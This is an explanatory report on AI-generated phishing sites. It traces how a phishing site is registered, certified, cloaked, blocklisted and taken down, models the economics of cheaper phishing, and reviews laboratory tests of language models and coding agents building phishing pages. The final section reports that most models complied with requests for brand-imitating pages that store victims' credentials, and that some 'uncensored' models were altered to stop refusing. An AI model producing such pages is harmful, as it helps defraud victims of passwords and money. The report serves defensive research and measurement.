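# Can phishing detection keep up with AI-generated phishing sites?

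## How a phishing site is set up, noticed and blocked

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker tries to obtain passwords, card numbers or other private data by posing as an organisation the victim trusts. Typically the attacker copies a login page and sends people a link to the copy. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports of phishing sites, counted 425,808 attacks in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023 (APWG, 2026).

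No single organisation observes a phishing site from setup to blocking. One company sells the domain name, another issues the certificate and another hosts the page, while mail providers and browser makers get involved later. Each records little beyond its own stage, so measuring how fast defenders work requires combining these organisations' records.

Suppose a phisher wants the passwords of customers of Northmoor Bank, an invented bank whose real site is northmoorbank.com. The clock times in this example are also invented, but the order of events follows *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which describes large campaigns. The attacker obtains infrastructure, sets up the site and sends out the link, and then victims arrive. After that, the browser warnings, the fraud with the stolen data and the end of the site can overlap or vary in order.

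### The address

On Monday at 10:00 the phisher buys northmoor-secure-login.top from a registrar, a company that sells domain names. The registrar passes the order to the registry, the organisation that manages all the names with a given ending, here .top. The site is now *registered*, and both can immediately see the registration, the payment and whatever contact details the buyer entered.

Outsiders depend mostly on the zone file, the registry's list of the domains that exist under its ending. Registries publish it as periodic snapshots, which ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, starts collecting at midnight UTC and has ready by 06:00, according to its *What are zone data and zone files?* page. Researchers can therefore see the Northmoor name on Tuesday morning, about twenty hours after its purchase. A name that enters and leaves the zone between two collections never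 appears in the snapshots. Registries must share these files only for generic endings such as .com and .top, not for country endings such as .de and .uk, according to ICANN's *About Zone File Access* (2013).

Anyone who knows a domain name can look up its registration record, but the record may not include the registration date. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, found dates this way for 62.4% of 690,502 phishing domains, and reached 76.3% by adding zone files, certificate logs and stored records of DNS lookups. For the remaining quarter, nobody outside the registry can say when the domain was registered.

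A phisher often buys a lookalike domain, one that people will mistake for a real organisation's. The usual tricks are a misspelling (goole.com), a substituted character (paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the l), added words (paypal-secure-login.com) and a different ending (.co for .com). Many phishers use none of these tricks. Of the domains that Lim and colleagues collected, 28.2% were random-looking strings, which a search for the organisation's name would miss.

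The phisher could also have broken into somebody else's website and hidden the fake page there. Such a compromised domain keeps the age and reputation it had under its innocent owner. This is less common than registering a new domain. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), from a consulting group that studies domain abuse, estimates that criminals registered 77% of phishing domains themselves, and Lim and colleagues put the share at 66.1% for 2021 to 2024. These estimates are based on rules of thumb. Strutt and Piscitello (2026), in *Phishing Landscape 2026*, treat every phishing domain as compromised unless they find signs of malicious registration, whereas Lim and colleagues look for brand names, near-misspellings, random strings and bulk purchases.

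The cheapest option is a free hosting platform, which lets anyone publish a site under the provider's domain, for instance as a subdomain of pages.dev. The phisher doesn't register a domain, so no new entry appears in the zone file, and only the provider sees the new account. As Strutt and Piscitello point out, the fake page also uses the provider's trusted name and valid certificate.

### The certificate

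At 10:30 the phisher obtains a certificate, a file that ties a domain to a cryptographic key and lets a browser open an encrypted HTTPS connection to it. The certificate authority that issues it checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a random value in the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses. The phisher does control northmoor-secure-login.top, so the request succeeds.

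Issuing a certificate leaves a record in a Certificate Transparency (CT) log, which is append-only and readable by anyone. According to the Certificate Transparency project, the authority first sends logs a precertificate, a version that browsers do not accept. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours. The authority then includes these timestamps in the final certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two, so a phisher cannot easily keep a certificate out of the logs and still have the page open normally in those browsers.

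Certificate Transparency logs exist to expose authorities that issue certificates to the wrong party, not to catch phishers. Treitz (2026) stresses in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that the logs make bad certificates visible but don't prevent them. But companies called monitors already scan the logs for names that match their customers' domains, and a scan for "northmoor" could turn up the fake site at the point *certified*, before any page exists. This is more useful the longer phishers wait before going live. A scan may find nothing for a site on a free hosting platform, because a certificate that the provider already holds can cover every new subdomain.

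### The page

On Tuesday at 09:00 the phisher uploads the fake login page, and the site is *live*. Few phishers write such a page from scratch, because most can use a phishing kit, a ready-made package of files that needs little technical knowledge. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) took apart 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and repeatedly found the same three parts: templates that imitate the brand, a channel that sends the stolen data to the phisher, and a filter that controls which visitors see the page.

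An ordinary phishing kit only collects a password, which is of limited use if the bank also requires a one-time code. A relay kit passes everything the victim types to the real site in real time and captures the session cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in. According to the security company Trend Micro, the relay kit Tycoon 2FA had about 2,000 users and had used more than 24,000 domains since August 2023.

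The hosting company can see the uploaded files if it checks them. Crawlers, the programs that security companies use to visit suspicious pages, can see the site once they have its address. The remaining trace is passive DNS, a stored history of which names people looked up and where those names led. According to *What is passive DNS?* (Fawcett, 2026), a guide from the data provider Spamhaus, sensors on the servers that perform lookups record the domain, the type of record, its value and the time, but nothing about who made the lookup. A first entry for the Northmoor name therefore shows only that someone looked it up. That may have been a customer, but it may equally have been a crawler or the phisher testing the page, so passive DNS gives only a rough date for *live* and an even rougher one for *first victim*.

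### The first victim and the first report

The phisher sends the link at noon. Email is the most common channel, but phishers also use text messages, phone calls, social media and search listings. If the link goes by email, a mail filter can now check both the message and the link. Some phishers hide the destination behind a redirection link, an innocent-looking address that forwards the visitor to another site.

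At 13:00 a customer enters a password. This point on the timeline, *first victim*, is the hardest to observe because usually only the phisher's own server records it. Oest and colleagues found a partial way round this. Many fake pages load images or scripts straight from the site they imitate, or send the victim back there afterwards, so the real company's web logs contain requests that identify the fake page. Working with a large financial company over the year to September 2019, they could use these requests to follow 39.1% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at that brand.

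Many phishing kits contain the access token of a Telegram bot, an automated account that receives the stolen data. Ousat and colleagues queried 292 of these bots every three hours for 101 days and collected 8,635 messages, which included 370 card numbers and 425 login codes sent by text message. This method works only where someone has obtained the kit's source code, so it doesn't give a general picture of victims.

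Eventually somebody reports the page, perhaps a customer, the bank or a mail provider, and a crawler checks it. But a cloaked site shows a harmless page or an error message to visitors that look like security crawlers, and the fake login to everybody else. In the sample that Ousat and colleagues studied, 600 kits (46.1%) compared the visitor's network address with a list of banned ones, and 312 looked up the visitor's internet provider, in one case turning away visitors whose provider had "University" in its name.

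Estimates of how many phishing kits use cloaking vary widely. Ousat and colleagues found no evasion of any kind in 21.8% of kits, whereas *PhishParrot* (2025), which presents a crawler built to get past cloaking, cites an earlier count in which 96.52% of 2,933 kits used it. The samples differ, and Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may have missed more sophisticated kits. Cloaking also distorts other measurements, because a site that evades every crawler never reaches a blocklist, and studies that take their phishing sites from blocklists will not count it.

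### The blocklist and the browser warning

The crawler gets through, and at 22:00 the address goes onto a blocklist, a list of known bad addresses that browsers, mail filters or DNS services use to warn or block. The site is now *listed*, but only for people whose software uses that list.

All the major browsers check addresses against such a service by default, and Chrome's is Google Safe Browsing. Chrome's standard protection used to check a copy of the list on the user's device, refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) switched it to a live check because, it said, most unsafe sites by then existed for less than ten minutes. Under the procedure in Google's *Real Time Mode*, the browser cuts the address into several shorter versions and turns each into a hash, a fixed-length string that stands in for the text. If any of these hashes is in a stored collection of likely-benign sites,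 the browser checks only the list on the device. Otherwise it sends the first four bytes of each hash to Google, through a relay server that hides the user's network address, and gets back every full hash on the blocklist that starts with those bytes. If one matches a full hash the browser computed, the user sees a warning. If the query fails, the browser uses the local list.

Because the hashes cover parts of an address as well as whole domains, Google can list one page on a compromised site without blocking the rest. However, a fake page under a host in the stored collection gets only the slower local check. The live check also cannot catch a site that Google has not yet confirmed as unsafe. Chrome's Enhanced mode, which users have to switch on, adds machine-learning models to catch such sites.

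### Takedown

A warning leaves the site running for anyone whose browser does not show it. Takedown removes the site itself. The registrar or registry can delete the domain name, suspend it so that it drops out of the zone file, or point it at a server that the registry controls (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025, *INFERMAL*). The hosting company can delete the page. On a compromised domain, only the host or the site's owner can sensibly act, since suspending the name would also cut off the legitimate website.

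GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, describes 2024 contract changes that oblige the registries and registrars of generic domain endings to stop or disrupt abuse such as phishing. Official statistics on this need some care, because ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* counts a case as resolved both when the registrar suspends the name and when the registrar had no actionable evidence.

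In the example, the registrar suspends the Northmoor name on Thursday at 16:00, and the site is *removed*. Lookups soon start to fail, and Friday's zone file no longer contains the name. If the host had deleted the page instead, the zone file would not have changed, and only a crawler would have detected the removal. Phishers also take down their own sites, so a site's disappearance does not prove that a defender acted.

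Takedowns can also target the suppliers of phishing services. In March 2026, Microsoft, acting under a court order and with Europol, seized 330 domains that ran one such service, Tycoon 2FA (Microsoft, 2026). The title of CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* indicates that the service survived.

### Six points on one clock

| Point | Time in the example | Who can see it, and where |
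|---|---|---|
| Registered | Monday 10:00 | Registrar and registry at once; outsiders in the next zone file snapshot |
| Certified | Monday 10:30 | Anyone, in CT logs, usually within a day |
| Live | Tuesday 09:00 | Host; crawlers that have the address; roughly, passive DNS |
| First victim | Tuesday 13:00 | Phisher; sometimes the imitated company, in its web logs |
| Listed | Tuesday 22:00 | The blocklist's operator and everyone who uses that list |
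| Removed | Thursday 16:00 | Registrar or host; outsiders through failed lookups, zone files or crawlers |

Detection latency is the time from a chosen starting point until the site is listed, and it depends heavily on that starting point. For the Northmoor site, it is 36 hours from registration, 13 hours from going live and 9 hours from the first victim. If the phisher had left the domain unused for an extra month, the latency from registration would have grown by a month, but no more customers would have lost passwords. Latency from registration is almost meaningless for a compromised domain, which someone else registered years earlier.

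Published figures count from different starting points. Lim and colleagues give a median of 16.3 days from registration for maliciously registered domains, while Oest and colleagues give an average of nine hours from the first victim's visit. The samples and years also differ, but the two starting points would produce very different numbers even for the same sites.

### What AI can take over

Generative AI can do most of the work between *certified* and *live*, and some of the work around it. It can copy the page, write the message, translate both, suggest lookalike names and write the scripts that put the site online. Strutt and Piscitello report that phishers use v0, an AI site builder from the hosting company Vercel, to make near-identical copies of brand pages with working logins. Vercel then supplies both the page and its free hosting.

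Phishing kits had already made much of this easy. The 1,300 kits that Ousat and colleagues collected, all from before 2024, covered 23 languages. AI adds decent fake pages for banks too small to have a dedicated kit, and perhaps pages that resemble no others. Defenders benefit from similarities between kits (126 of the 1,300 carried an identical list of banned addresses), and freshly written code would remove that clue.

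A phisher still depends on other people for a domain or hosting account, a certificate, and a way to reach victims, such as a mail server, a batch of phone numbers or hijacked social media accounts, even if software places the orders. The suppliers' terms seem to matter. Nosyk and colleagues compared malicious registrations across combinations of registrar and domain ending. They found 49% more for each dollar off the price, 88% more where the registrar included free services such as web hosting, and 401% more where it let software register names or open accounts. Restrictions on who may register went with 63% fewer. These are correlations, and a registrar that is cheap and automated may be lax in other ways that the model does not capture. Still, the strongest association was with registration by software, which an automated phishing operation would need.

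Phishers have not run short of domain names so far. Interisle (2026) told ICANN's board in June that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of the generic-ending domains registered in 2025, for phishing or other malicious activity.

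## What economic models say about cheaper phishing

If AI cuts the cost of a fake login site, phishers do not necessarily gain an advantage, because defenders can use the same tools and new phishers may compete for the same victims. The relevant measure is the offense-defense balance, which compares attackers' cost of gaining a given amount with defenders' cost of preventing that gain.

Researchers disagree about how AI will shift the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security generally. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) expects attackers to benefit more in the short term and counts phishing among the attacks for which criminals already use AI on a large scale. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders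 do, considers how AI might change each, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

Even within phishing, some of Lohn's arguments favour attackers and others favour defenders. Attackers need only one success, so a phisher who loses forty sites to blocklists can still profit from the forty-first. Defence also has to be reliable, because a browser that wrongly blocks a real bank does harm, a problem phishers don't have. But defenders control some of the conditions attackers work under, since banks choose how their customers log in and registries set the rules for buying domain names. Which of these matters most depends on how the costs and gains combine.

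### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models concerns unknown software flaws. Suppose a program contains N of them. The attacker's effort A turns up A flaws at random, and the defender's effort D turns up D flaws, which the defender repairs. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so for efforts up to N the expected number is

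A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort searching for them, the attacker can expect to end up with 0.9 usable flaws. That rises to 2.5 at five units each, falls back to 0.9 at nine, and reaches zero at ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A tool that makes searching more productive for both sides has the same effect as more effort from both, so AI could help attackers at first and defenders later.

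They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- Full defence of any one point leaves the attacker with almost nothing there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At lower spending, some points lie open.
- The attacker's overall success depends on success at the individual points.

Garfinkel and Dafoe mention phishing only as a case for future work. Whether it meets their conditions depends on what counts as a point. If each fake site is a point, most of the conditions hold reasonably well. A site that browsers block before anyone visits earns nothing, but many sites go unblocked for a while. A phisher's income is the sum of what the sites bring in. But defenders cannot cover every point, because phishers can always create new addresses. A browser could refuse all unfamiliar addresses, but it would also block new legitimate sites.

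Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of missile defence is a closer match. They doubt that a ship could ever fill the air around it with interceptors, and if it can't, the number of hits grows with the size of the battle. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, on average ten of 100 missiles get through, and 100 of 1,000. Similarly, if blocklists catch nine fake sites in ten, a tenfold increase in fake sites would let ten times as many through, even if defenders expanded their checks as fast as phishers expanded their output.

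The result changes if each point is an account instead of a site. A bank has a finite number of accounts, and a login method that a fake site cannot capture protects an account no matter which web address the phisher uses next. Defenders could in principle protect nearly every account, provided customers do not keep a password as a backup.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result about safeguards on AI systems. If the set of possible attacks is finite, testers always have some minimum chance of finding each remaining one, and repairs work and last, defenders eventually cover them all. If the set keeps growing, defenders still cover each attack eventually but may never have covered all of them at once. By analogy, a blocklist could eventually add every phishing site and still, at any given hour, lack some that are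 collecting passwords. Phishing sites are also often listed too late, because adding a site after its last victim protects no one.

Defenders can do better than this if finding one site helps them find others. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and wears down the defences already in place. Bono compares the effect of one more unit of AI on each side. In the version where a fixed capacity for analysis has to stretch over N places, the ratio before either side has invested is

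R = k × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

When R is above 1, an extra unit has more effect for the attacker than for the defender. The constant k combines the strength of each side's AI with the breadth of the defender's monitoring, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which a warning in one place helps detection in another. If k is 0.5 and there are ten places to defend, R falls from 5 when γ is 0 to 2.6 when γ is 0.1, so even a little sharing of warnings nearly halves it. When γ is 1, R is 0.5.

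Bono's N counts the systems of one organisation, so applying the formula to fake sites is again an analogy. The counterpart of γ would be the code shared by sites built from the same phishing kit. If AI made that code more varied, γ would fall, which could hurt defenders even if the price of a site stayed the same. Bono also argues, outside the formal model, that organisations share too little information because each contributor gets only a fraction of the benefit. Browser blocklists partly solve this, since one company pools reports for all its users.

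All these models assume that defenders respond. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organisations barely invest in security. They cite UK government figures showing that 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Some of these firms may have reasoned, correctly until now, that they were not worth attacking, but cheap custom-made attacks undermine that reasoning. If a bank neglects security, its customers still get browser warnings, because the browser's maker pays for them, but only the bank can change how they log in.

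### More phishers, the same victims

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) concludes that cheaper phishing can reduce the total amount stolen. It compares phishing with fishing in open waters. Anyone may join in, and the stock of money that phishers can steal is limited and refills slowly. Each theft leaves less for other phishers, and victims become more careful with what they have left. Newcomers keep arriving until phishing pays no more per hour than whatever else they could do.

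In an invented example, phishing brings in $40 an hour when hardly anyone does it, and the average return falls steadily to zero as total effort approaches 100,000 hours a year. If an hour costs a phisher $10, mostly in lost earnings from other work, people keep joining until the average return falls to $10. At that point they put in 75,000 hours and steal $750,000 a year. If automation cuts the cost to $4, effort rises to 90,000 hours, the average return drops to $4 and the total stolen falls to $360,000.

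If phishing was expensive to begin with, however, making it cheaper increases total thefts. A fall in cost from $30 to $20 an hour would raise effort from 25,000 to 50,000 hours and thefts from $750,000 to $1 million. So the argument holds only if phishers have already passed the level of effort that brings in the most total income. Herley and Florêncio thought they had, partly because a survey by the research firm Gartner estimated that 66% of the population had received phishing emails. That is weak support, since someone who has deleted dozens of crude emails may still fall for a convincing one that appears to come from their own credit union.

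The argument also requires the number of potential victims to stay the same. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its simple model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. High development costs push attackers towards products with millions of users. By lowering these costs, language models make smaller groups worth attacking. In one demonstration, a language model built phishing pages for uncommon network devices. In the invented example, if AI tools added enough new victims that phishers needed 250,000 hours to exhaust them, phishers with costs of $4 an hour would steal $900,000, more than before automation.

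Herley and Florêncio also estimated actual losses. They took 0.37% of 165 million US internet users to have typed a password into a phishing site each year, assumed that half of them lost control of an account, and multiplied by a median loss of $200. This gave $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of Gartner's figure. They warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, and it predates relay kits, so it is a poor guide to losses today. Their more lasting point is that counts of phishing activity measure attackers' effort, so thefts could be rising, steady or falling when the Anti-Phishing Working Group reports a record month.

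Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that an implausible story saves scammers time by putting off most of the people who would reply but never pay. By the same logic, pursuing someone is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of trying. If the gain is $1,000 and each attempt takes $50 of labour, the chance has to be above 5%. If a chatbot does the work for $1, the chance only has to be above 0.1%. This reasoning fits phone scams and long conversations better than fake login pages, where one more unpromising visitor costs the phisher almost nothing.

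### The return on one site

A small model in the spirit of Carlini and colleagues' makes it possible to compare defences directly. For a single phishing site,

return = n × p × w × F(L) − c

where n is the number of people who would visit if nobody blocked the site, p is the share of visitors who give usable credentials, w is what each set of credentials is worth to the phisher, and c is the cost of the site. L is the detection latency, counted here from the moment the site goes live, and F(L) is the share of visitors who arrive before the block.

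Suppose, for illustration, that n is 100, p is 5% and w is $20. A site that is never blocked then brings in $100. If it is blocked after 15% of its visitors have arrived, it brings in only $15. At that income, a site that costs $20 loses $5, while one that costs $2 makes $13.

Defenders would have to cut F(L) from 0.15 to 0.02 through faster blocking to bring the $2 site back to break-even. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an attack stops being profitable once the chance of stopping it exceeds 1 minus the ratio of its cost to its benefit. With a benefit of $100, that threshold is 80% for a $20 site and 98% for a $2 site. The rest of the model fits phishing poorly because its agents both attack and defend, and they copy whichever neighbours do well.

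How much faster blocking would have to be depends on when visitors arrive. If they came at an even rate over 24 hours, the site would have to be blocked within 3 hours 36 minutes for an F(L) of 0.15, and within 29 minutes for 0.02. Real visits may bunch together soon after the phisher sends the link, which would make these deadlines shorter.

Listing phishing sites faster may not be enough. Suppose only 90% of visitors use software that checks the list. Even if the site appeared on the list the instant it went live, the other 10% would bring in $10, and the $2 site would still make an $8 profit. To make it unprofitable, the list would have to protect at least 98% of visitors.

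The phisher's average return also depends on the average of F(L) across all sites, which a typical latency may not reflect. If defenders blocked 85% of sites before the first visit and never found the remaining 15%, the median latency would look excellent, but the average F(L) would be 0.15 and phishers would earn as much as in the original example. Cloaking could produce this split.

Defenders can also reduce p. With F(L) at 0.15, the $2 site breaks even when p falls from 5% to about 0.67%. If 90% of accounts used a login that a fake site cannot steal, p would be 0.5% and the site would lose $0.50, but it would make $0.50 if it cost $1. Blocking would still be necessary, because at that p a $2 site that nobody blocked would make $8. Moderate reductions in both F(L) and p can be enough because the two are multiplied. For example, the $2 site also breaks even with F(L) at 0.05 and p at 2%.

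### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of attracting visitors. If the phisher pays m to attract each one, the return becomes n × (p × w × F(L) − m) − c. In the example, each visitor is worth 15 cents on average, so even a free site would lose money if attracting each visitor cost more than that. As the price of sites approaches zero, whether phishing is profitable therefore depends on the cost of reaching people.

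AI lowers part of that cost. According to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), generating one personalised email costs between $0.002 and $0.004 at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices. If one recipient in 100 clicked, the text would cost 20 to 40 cents per visitor, too much for the site in the example. If one in ten clicked, it would cost 2 to 4 cents. Cheaper models and reused text reduce this cost further, but the phisher still has to pay to deliver the message.

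Attackers also have fixed costs to spread over many targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimated that developing an automated system takes about 260 hours, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage. An attacker would need 2,859 targets to recover this under the most favourable assumptions and 54,123 under the least favourable. AI that writes the software would cut those hours and make smaller campaigns profitable.

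Herley and Florêncio's crowding effect is also missing. Suppose 13,300 people a year click on phishing links, however many sites there are. At $20 a site, phishers in the example would keep adding sites until there were 100, with about 133 visitors each. At $2, they would stop at 1,000 sites, with about 13 visitors each, and the total stolen would still be $2,000. Sites with fewer visitors may also be harder to find, because fewer people might report them. If so, F(L) and the amount stolen would both rise.

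The cost of a site is hard to define because a phisher can put many pages under one domain name. A $10 domain with 20 pages costs 50 cents per page, but the phisher risks losing all 20 at once if a blocklist operator lists the whole domain.

The formula leaves out what defenders spend. AI could make it cheaper for them to inspect pages, which could let them check more sites or check them sooner. How much that reduces F(L) depends partly on false alarms, because an operator who fears blocking real businesses will wait for stronger evidence.

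Finally, if passkeys lower p, phishers may instead steal sessions through malware, exploit account recovery or phone the victim. Bono expects attackers with a lot to gain to switch to simpler methods when a defence works rather than give up. So even if fake sites lost money, fraud as a whole could still be profitable.

### Quantities to measure

The break-even points in the example indicate how precise the measurements need to be. Each row of the table changes one quantity and leaves the others at their illustrative values.

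| Quantity | Illustrative value | Break-even value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors per site, n | 100 | 13 | Server logs; web logs of the imitated company |
| Share who give usable credentials, p | 5% | 0.67% | Credentials recovered from phishing kits, compared with visits |
| Value per set of credentials, w | $20 | $2.67 | Banks' records of actual fraud |
| Share who arrive before the block, F(L) | 0.15 | 0.02 | Visit times matched to listing times |
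| Cost per site, c | $2 | $15 | Prices of domains, hosting, kits and AI tools |
| Cost of attracting a visitor, m | $0 | $0.13 | Prices of mail, text-message and advertising services |

Coverage belongs on the list as well, since F(L) as defined here assumes that everyone has the protection.

Estimates of w need particular care. Herley and Florêncio describe a survey for the US Federal Trade Commission that put identity-theft losses at $15.6 billion. The analysts excluded one respondent's doubtful claim of $485,000, and including it would have raised the estimate to $27.9 billion. Victims' losses can also differ from the thief's gain, and only the thief's gain enters the formula.

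Separate averages for each quantity are not enough, because the quantities affect one another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has probabilities that depend on others, and uses AI-assisted phishing as an example. Such a network could account for the possibility that a site with few visitors also takes longer to detect, which multiplying an average n by an average F(L) would miss.

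## Laboratory tests of AI-made phishing pages

In the model of a single phishing site, AI tools could directly change the site's cost and the share of visitors who give usable credentials. Laboratory tests give fair estimates of what a page costs, but much less evidence of what share of visitors it would fool, because none of them counted real people entering real passwords.

### The 2023 experiments

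The earliest tests used chatbots that newer models have since surpassed. *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT* (2023) used ChatGPT to imitate 50 brands. A later, broader study, *From Chatbots to PhishBots* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Three coders rated the appearance of 80 pages from each chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of GPT-4's pages scored above 4, while about 80% of Bard's scored 2.8 or lower.

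Every chatbot supplied all the requested functions for a plain login page in at least eight of ten attempts. They did so in two to eight of ten attempts for a harder design, a fake browser window drawn inside the page. The three people who wrote the requests ranged from a security specialist to a student who had taken a course, but they needed similar numbers of requests. All three could program, so the result may not hold for complete novices.

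Begou, Vinoy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Dark Side of AI*, went further and used GPT-3.5 to automate domain registration and hosting. They generated phishing pages for 25 of 80 brands, at about four minutes each. Most of the other login pages were too long for the model to process. In a separate trial, 16 of 20 complete deployments worked, and the whole process took about ten minutes on average. The registrar's checks blocked the team's first attempts, which used random-looking domain names.

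A fake LinkedIn page made with an AI model scored 99.6% on an automated measure of image similarity. But ordinary software had first copied the real page, and the model then altered that copy, so the score is weak evidence of the model's own ability to design a page.

### A test of 14 models

In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models write phishing pages from scratch. They tested four models that they class as commercial (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4), six smaller open models, and four "uncensored" ones, which are open models altered to stop them refusing requests. Each model had to imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, and write the server code that stores whatever the victim enters.

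The models received seven kinds of input. Four were text only: a plain request, a request describing the page's functions, one describing its appearance, and one including the real page's HTML. The other three combined a written request with a screenshot. The uncensored models cannot read images, so they received only the four text inputs.

This produced 30,192 attempts. The models rarely refused. They returned something in 96.8% of cases, and 96.2% of those outputs (28,121) displayed as a usable page. Nobody edited the code by hand, but the researchers regenerated 9,383 weak outputs with more specific requests. The published rates describe the revised set, so they are probably higher than a phisher would get from single attempts, though perhaps close to what a persistent one would get.

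### How closely the pages resemble the originals

Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online, showed them each generated page beside the real one, and had them rate the visual similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The main results use 36 of the 61 raters, with 10 or 11 ratings for each combination of model and brand. The average score was 2.02, with commercial models at 2.64, open ones at 1.84 and uncensored ones at 1.66. Wells Fargo, whose login page is the most crowded of the four, got the lowest scores.

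The average rating of 2.02 probably understates the danger, because a phisher can generate twenty pages and publish the best one. Victims also see the fake page alone, often on a phone, and have to compare it with their memory of the real one. The researchers chose pages evenly from several quality levels, so the average does not describe a typical output. They also report no ratings for real phishing kits, so it is unclear whether pages averaging 2.02 are worse than those phishers already use.

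The models reproduced brand names far more often than logos. The name appeared on 84.4% of usable pages and a recognisable logo on 18.2%. Among 64 real phishing kits for the same four brands, the figures were 90.6% and 42.2%. Kits usually include the company's own image file, whereas a model has to redraw the logo in code.

Part of the logo result looks like a measurement error. The Google image-recognition service used to search for logos found none on any Wells Fargo page, including the 19 from real kits. Yet Phishpedia, a phishing detector that also works by matching logos, recognised the brand on nine of those 19. Without Wells Fargo, the share of pages with a detected logo rises to about 24% for the models and 60% for the kits. The gap remains, but both original figures are too low.

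Screenshots seemed to improve the pages. Pages made with a screenshot averaged between 2.35 and 2.54, compared with 1.35 to 2.07 for pages made from text alone. But the text-only averages include the uncensored models, which were among the weakest, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

### Whether the pages work

Even a convincing phishing page is useless to an attacker if it fails to capture the password. Saha Roy and colleagues had checked only whether the requested parts were present. Ji and colleagues tested each page with a program that opened it, entered and submitted invented credentials, and checked whether they had reached a file on the server. Of the usable pages, 10,889 (38.7%) passed this test.

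In the most common failure, with 7,061 cases, the server reported success but saved nothing. In another 4,028 cases, submitting the form had no effect, and 1,859 pages had no form at all. The main difficulty was getting the page and the server code to work together, which is harder than writing either one alone.

The table shows that results varied widely between models. It pools the logo and Phishpedia counts, which Ji and colleagues publish separately for each brand.

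| Source of pages | Similarity (1 to 5) | Stores credentials | Recognisable logo | Flagged by Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 89.7% | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 4 | 2.36 | 79.1% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.94 | 70.9% | 43.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.67 | 50.5% | 24.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.20 | 33.6% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| All 14 models | 2.02 | 38.7% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
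| 64 real kits | not rated | 57.8% | 42.2% | 53.1% |

Three models did better than the real kits, of which 37 (57.8%) worked. This comparison favors the models because the researchers counted 13 kits as failures that they could not test. Those kits contained only a placeholder where the phisher's address should go. If all 13 would have worked with an address filled in, the kits' rate would be 78.1%, above Gemini's and almost equal to Llama 4's. Leaving them out gives 72.5%. The researchers also tested the kits differently, checking the address to which the stolen data would go instead of looking for a saved file.

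GPT-5.1 did much worse than the older GPT-4.1. It refused more often, and when it did answer, it mostly produced generic login pages without the brand's name. In 347 cases its code sent the visitor to another page without recording the password. Ji and colleagues cautiously suggest that these redirects may suppress the theft. If so, the low score reflects the model's training to avoid harm more than a lack of skill.

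*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) tested 40 coding agents, which are models that can create files and run programs. Each had five attempts at copying a website from a screenshot, and none refused. GPT-5 produced a viewable page in four of its five attempts, with a similarity score of 96%. GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro produced one every time, but GPT-5.2 Codex scored 92% and Gemini 3 Pro only 21%. The similarity scores run from exactly 0% for one model to exactly 100% for another, which suggests they were rescaled so that the worst result became 0% and the best became 100%. A score of 92% may therefore mean that the pages were close to the best in the test, not that they were nearly identical to the original.

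Llama 4 Maverick did well in Ji and colleagues' test but failed all five attempts in Malloy and Tegawende's. Ji and colleagues asked models for code and saved it themselves, while Malloy and Tegawende's coding agents had to work inside a programming environment, which several models struggled with. A model's score in one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to what it could do in a different setup.

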